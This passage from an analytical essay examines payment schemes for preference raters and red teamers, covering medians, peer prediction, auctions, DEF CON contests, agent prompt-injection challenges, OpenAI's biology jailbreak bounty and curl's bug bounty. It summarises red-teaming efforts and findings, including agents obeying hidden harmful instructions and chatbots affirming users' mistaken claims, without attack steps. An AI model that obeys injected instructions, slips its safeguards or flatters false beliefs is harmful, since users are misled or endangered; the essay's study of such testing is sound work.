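Adding raters makes the first term smaller and the second larger. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. That would be a lot to ask of volunteers, who averaged only about 46 tasks each at OpenAssistant. The formula is an upper limit, so the method may do better in practice.

The first term shrinks only if the median gets close to the mean as more people take part, which doesn't always happen. Suppose 60 per cent of people give warmth a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 4. The mean is 1, so a warm model would give people more value in total. But the median is −1 however many raters there are, so the method would make the model cold. Using the median limits the influence of people who pretend to care a lot, but it also limits the influence of people who really do.

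The median also fails if people can create fake raters. In the example with values of 2, 4 and 9, suppose the third rater opens two more accounts and reports 9 from each. The five reports are now 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9, so the median rises to 9 without the rater misreporting any preference. To guard against strategic raters, a project therefore has to know who its raters are, and the market in false accounts suggests that this is difficult even for companies that check identity papers.

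### Paying people for the truth

Some economists and computer scientists have designed payments that make honesty the most profitable choice. One family of these payments, called peer prediction, doesn't need an answer key because it pays each rater according to how their choices compare with another rater's. Paying raters just for agreeing wouldn't work, because they could all click the left-hand answer every time. A better rule pays them based on how often they agree on the same pair of answers, minus how often their choices match on different pairs.

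Suppose two honest raters with similar tastes agree on 70 per cent of pairs, and the better answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right.

| What the two raters do | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly, with similar tastes | 70% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Always pick the left-hand answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
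| Copy the same chatbot | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Judge honestly, with opposite tastes | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

The rule rewards honest work more than lazy clicking, but this assumes that raters can't coordinate and can match other people's choices only by reading the answers. Chatbots give them another way to match, and two raters who secretly copy the same chatbot earn more than twice as much as two who do the work.

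The rule also assumes that honest people tend to agree. A rater whose tastes are the opposite of most people's would score −0.2 by being honest and 0.2 by always reporting the opposite of what they think. Peer prediction would therefore suit fact-checking, where honest raters should mostly agree. It would be a bad way to learn what a varied public wants, because it would pay people with unusual tastes to misreport them.

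Auction-style rules work differently. They charge people for the effect of their reports on everyone else, which makes honesty the best strategy for each person acting alone. Suppose one rater says style A is worth $9 more to them than style B, while two others say B is worth $4 and $2 more to them than A. A wins by $9 to $6, and the first rater pays the $6 that the others lose. If A were really worth only $5 more to the first rater, exaggerating to win would mean paying $6 for something worth $5 to them.

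This assumes that people can put a price on how a chatbot behaves and can afford to pay it, so rich people's preferences would count for more. It also assumes that each person has one account. If the first rater said $7 from each of two accounts, A would win by $14 to $6. Neither account would have to pay, because A would still win by $7 to $6 with only one of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals to use rules like this in training AI, but they think payments are often impractical and designed their median method to work without them.

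Both kinds of payment could put volunteers off. Peer prediction pays people by results and gives most of them less than the maximum, the type of reward that most reduced interest in the psychology experiments. Volunteers might also take it as a sign that the organisers expect them to lie. An auction-style rule would charge volunteers for having an influence, which many would find even stranger. But the harm isn't certain, because the small performance bonus that Abel and colleagues offered to people writing charity appeals did no detectable damage. A project could test this by offering such a payment to a random half of its volunteers and counting how many from each half were still contributing a month after the payment ended.

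These payments are also better suited to paid raters than to committed volunteers. A bonus of 20 cents may persuade someone to read two answers instead of guessing, but it is unlikely to sway a volunteer who believes that the model will mislead millions of people unless it learns to answer differently. With volunteers like that, a project would do better to limit each person's influence on the result, for example by capping how many of their comparisons it uses. Like the median, a cap works only if nobody can open a second account.

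## Do prizes and bounties displace volunteer red teaming?

Nobody has shown that prizes and bounties displace volunteer red teaming. People were probing chatbots for fun, out of concern and for recognition before there was much money in it, and no study has followed them to see whether prizes changed what they did. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. Curl, a well-known software project, stopped paying bounties in 2026 and soon received more genuine reports than before, though better AI tools probably explain most of the increase.

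Red teaming differs from rating answers because other people can often check a finding. A developer can repeat the test to see whether the model fails again, so it can pay for results without having to trust the tester, but it is difficult to decide which results to pay for.

### Why people do it for nothing

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the people who posted most about this online, then asked each of them to suggest others.

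Most of the red teamers did it mainly for its own sake and in their own time. One described losing an hour or two to a question they hadn't meant to pursue, and another said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what the technology might do. One wanted the public to see that the head of OpenAI did not have the technology under control.

Some volunteers had more practical motives. A few already did this work for a company, one hoped to be hired to do it, and many mentioned the credit they got from other enthusiasts. One person's post reached about 100,000 people. A cash prize would therefore not be these volunteers' first outside reward, and it might matter less to them than an audience.

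The volunteers also swapped ideas in group chats, built on each other's attempts and credited each other's ideas. A prize for the first person to report a flaw would give them a reason to keep a flaw secret until they had reported it. The number of participants might not fall, but each person would have fewer ideas to build on.

Inie and colleagues looked for people who posted publicly, so their sample probably overrepresents red teamers who enjoy sharing. Contests can also bring people in. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that taking part in a competition sparked the interest of some of the researchers interviewed, who study red teaming.

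### DEF CON before and after bounties

In August 2023 DEF CON held what was then the largest public red-teaming event. About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 took part over two and a half days, choosing from 21 challenges. They held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 for judging. The judges accepted 2,702, or 42 per cent. (The slides say 45 per cent, which doesn't match their own counts.)

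The top three contestants each won a graphics processor worth $4,500. The prizes averaged about $6 per participant, so the event was close to unpaid.

It produced some useful findings. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that 76 per cent of submitted attempts to get faulty maths succeeded, compared with 61 per cent of attempts to get false geography and only 20 per cent of attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights abuses. The chatbots also tended to go along with mistaken claims in people's questions, a problem ordinary users could run into without trying. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the event's report, suggested that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' mistaken beliefs.

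Contestants didn't spread their effort evenly across the challenges. The most popular attracted 2,350 conversations, and the least popular, in which contestants looked for inconsistent treatment of minority and majority groups, attracted 191. A developer relying on volunteers might have to pay someone to cover the topics volunteers avoid.

The 2024 event offered cash. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 fund.

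Participation in 2024 was less than a quarter of what it was in 2023, but the bounties may not be the reason. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that the 2023 event had White House support and asked for single prompts that produced a bad answer. In 2024 contestants had to document flaws in one model, which is slower and less exciting work.

Contestants' behaviour during the event is more informative. The organisers wanted evidence that the model failed systematically, but many people sent in single examples. To keep them interested, the organisers began paying $50 for an interesting example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Contestants then sent in so many examples of one common type that the organisers stopped paying $50 for that type at the end of the first day.

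Suppose a tester can either produce a $50 example every 20 minutes or find one $500 flaw in an eight-hour day. The examples pay $1,200 a day, so the tester has no financial reason to look for the flaw. If the organisers pay each person for at most five examples, the tester earns $250 in under two hours and then has a reason to try something harder.

The small payments did some good, though. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his early reports. He then earned some $50 awards, followed by two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, and finished with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues, who organised the event, believe he would have given up without the early awards. This is their opinion about one man, but it suggests that a token payment can encourage people if they take it as a sign of progress. In the charity-collecting experiment, where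 a token payment seemed to make some people give up, the payment was not a sign of progress.

Red-teaming results are easier to check than preferences, but checking these reports also took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review, and they sent most back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. Some cases had no clear answer, since the same output can be harmless for one user but dangerous for another, or illegal in one country but ordinary elsewhere.

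### Prizes in 2025 and 2026

Much public red teaming now happens in contests run by the company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which people competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. A later contest, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, tested whether agents would obey harmful instructions hidden in material they were given. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people held 271,588 chats and made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded.

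That averages 585 chats per person and one success for every 31 chats. People clearly put in a lot of effort, but they found fewer than 8,648 separate weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and task, so a slightly reworded version would count again.

The contest became a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty with large prizes, which several AI developers are funding together, and calls it the largest AI red-teaming challenge so far.

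AI companies also run bounties. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get past the model's safeguards on all five biology test questions with a single prompt. OpenAI's separate *Safety Bug Bounty* pays nothing for making a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find, so people can't earn money from the easiest findings.

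Companies also hire testers privately, but there are few public figures on how many they hire or what they pay. No one counts the people who still probe models for fun outside the contests, either. Paid red teaming has grown, but it is unknown whether it has replaced unpaid work or added to it.

### When Google raised its rewards

Software companies have more experience with bounties. According to *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), they usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, and some schemes offer no money, only a chance to gain reputation. The paper also cites a finding that organisations offering more money received more reports.

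That could simply mean that large companies with many flaws pay well. A better test came in July 2024, when Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its least sensitive systems unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the six months after the change with the 18 months before it.

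The number of flaws people found rose by about 13 a month, or 37 per cent, though the researchers couldn't firmly attribute the overall rise to the money. The evidence is stronger for the most valuable findings. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average reward for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. There was no significant rise in any kind of flaw found through two other Google schemes that hadn't changed their rewards.

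The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but existing participants turned to more serious flaws, and a small group of unusually productive people joined. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant. Professionals look for flaws to earn income and go where the pay is good. Others happen to find a flaw while using a product, and as long as the reward covers the trouble of writing it up, a larger one makes little difference to them. Most participants seem to be the second kind.

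If AI red teaming is similar, bigger prizes would neither attract nor repel most of the people who notice a chatbot behaving oddly. But Google was already paying before the change, so the study can't show what happens when a scheme starts paying for the first time.

Some of Google's gain may also have come from researchers leaving competitors' schemes. None of the most productive newcomers had moved from Google's other schemes, and no other large company raised its rewards at the time. AI companies bidding for the same few experts could similarly end up paying more for much the same total effort.

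The closest evidence that a bounty reduces unpaid work is still the study of Python, whose maintainers reported fewer bugs once outsiders could earn money for finding security flaws.

### curl stops paying

curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. In April 2019 it began offering a bounty for reports of security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed flaws and cost just over $100,000, or roughly $1,200 per flaw. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, considered this good value until people began sending in long, confident, false reports written by AI. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that these made up about 20 per cent of submissions. Only about 5 per cent of all submissions were real vulnerabilities.

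The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said payment gave people "too strong incentives" to find and invent problems. At the same time, curl stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a website that many bounty hunters use. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March but did not resume payments.

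| Period | Paid? | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Fell sharply | Not given |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

In spring 2026, curl received twice as many reports as in 2025 and confirmed three times the share, which means about six times as many real flaws (spring figures from Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). By late May, it was getting more than one report a day.

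Stenberg attributes the better reports to improved AI tools, not to a change in who was reporting once the money was gone. When someone online asked what the project had done to improve its reports, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Nearly all the good reports also came from people using AI, but the AI had become much better at finding real flaws. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they were seeing the same thing.

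The bounty can't fully explain the earlier flood of false reports either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, and found that their report volume had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's soared. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the problem, and he may be right, but something else must have drawn so many false reports to curl in particular.

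The February fall is the only sign that people left because the money stopped. It lasted about a month, and the move away from HackerOne could explain it just as well.

Curl's experience shows that a project can stop paying for reports and still receive plenty of good ones, at least when AI makes them easy to produce. This doesn't mean that volunteers came back, because reports curl doesn't pay for may come from people whose employers pay them to write them. In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's automated scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl for years. In November, after curl had signed up for regular scans, it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities from the same service in one email. Stenberg and the other maintainers confirmed five as minor vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

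Checking reports has become the bottleneck. The maintainers were so worn out that they refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, and since late October they have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, partly so that others can help. Stenberg would like companies that use curl to fund more developers. He considered charging a fee for each report but thought it would be a nuisance to run and deter some people with real findings. A red-teaming project with plenty of AI-assisted reports might likewise do better to pay the people who check them.

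Other projects have since stopped paying. The file-sharing company Nextcloud suspended its payments because of false AI-written reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, stopped because the shared fund that had paid its rewards since 2016 was paused, according to its *Discontinuing Security Bug Bounties*. Node.js is a better test than curl because it didn't end its bounty in response to bad reports. Researchers could compare the reports it receives with those sent to similar projects that still pay, which would help separate the effect of money from that of better AI.

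### Secrecy

Bounties for AI models often require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may matter more to volunteers than the money. The agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty covers participants' prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* states that the company kept the agreement when it extended the scheme to a newer model.

OpenAI has a good reason to require secrecy, since a published way around the safeguards could help someone make a weapon. But the people Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted to share what they found, learn from others and in some cases warn the public. People who sign can't do any of this with their findings, or show the work to a future employer.

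The prize may not make up for the secrecy. For example, a tester who spends 40 hours on the challenge with a 2 per cent chance of winning the $25,000 would earn $500 on average, or $12.50 an hour. Someone who tests models for the audience might prefer to spend an afternoon on one they are free to write about. Professionals who are used to confidential work would probably mind less, so secrecy could change who takes part even if it doesn't reduce how many do.

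This is a guess from people's stated motives, because nobody seems to have measured how many testers turn down a bounty over its secrecy terms. To measure this, a company could invite a few hundred people to test a model on a less dangerous topic than biology and tell a random half that they may publish their findings once the flaws are fixed. It could then compare how many in each half signed up and what they found.

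Paid red teaming can be public. The contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had a live leaderboard and added entries to open tests that other researchers could use. When the details are too dangerous to publish, a company could still name the people who found a flaw and say how serious it was. Nextcloud no longer pays for reports, but it still credits people by name when it publishes the flaws they found.
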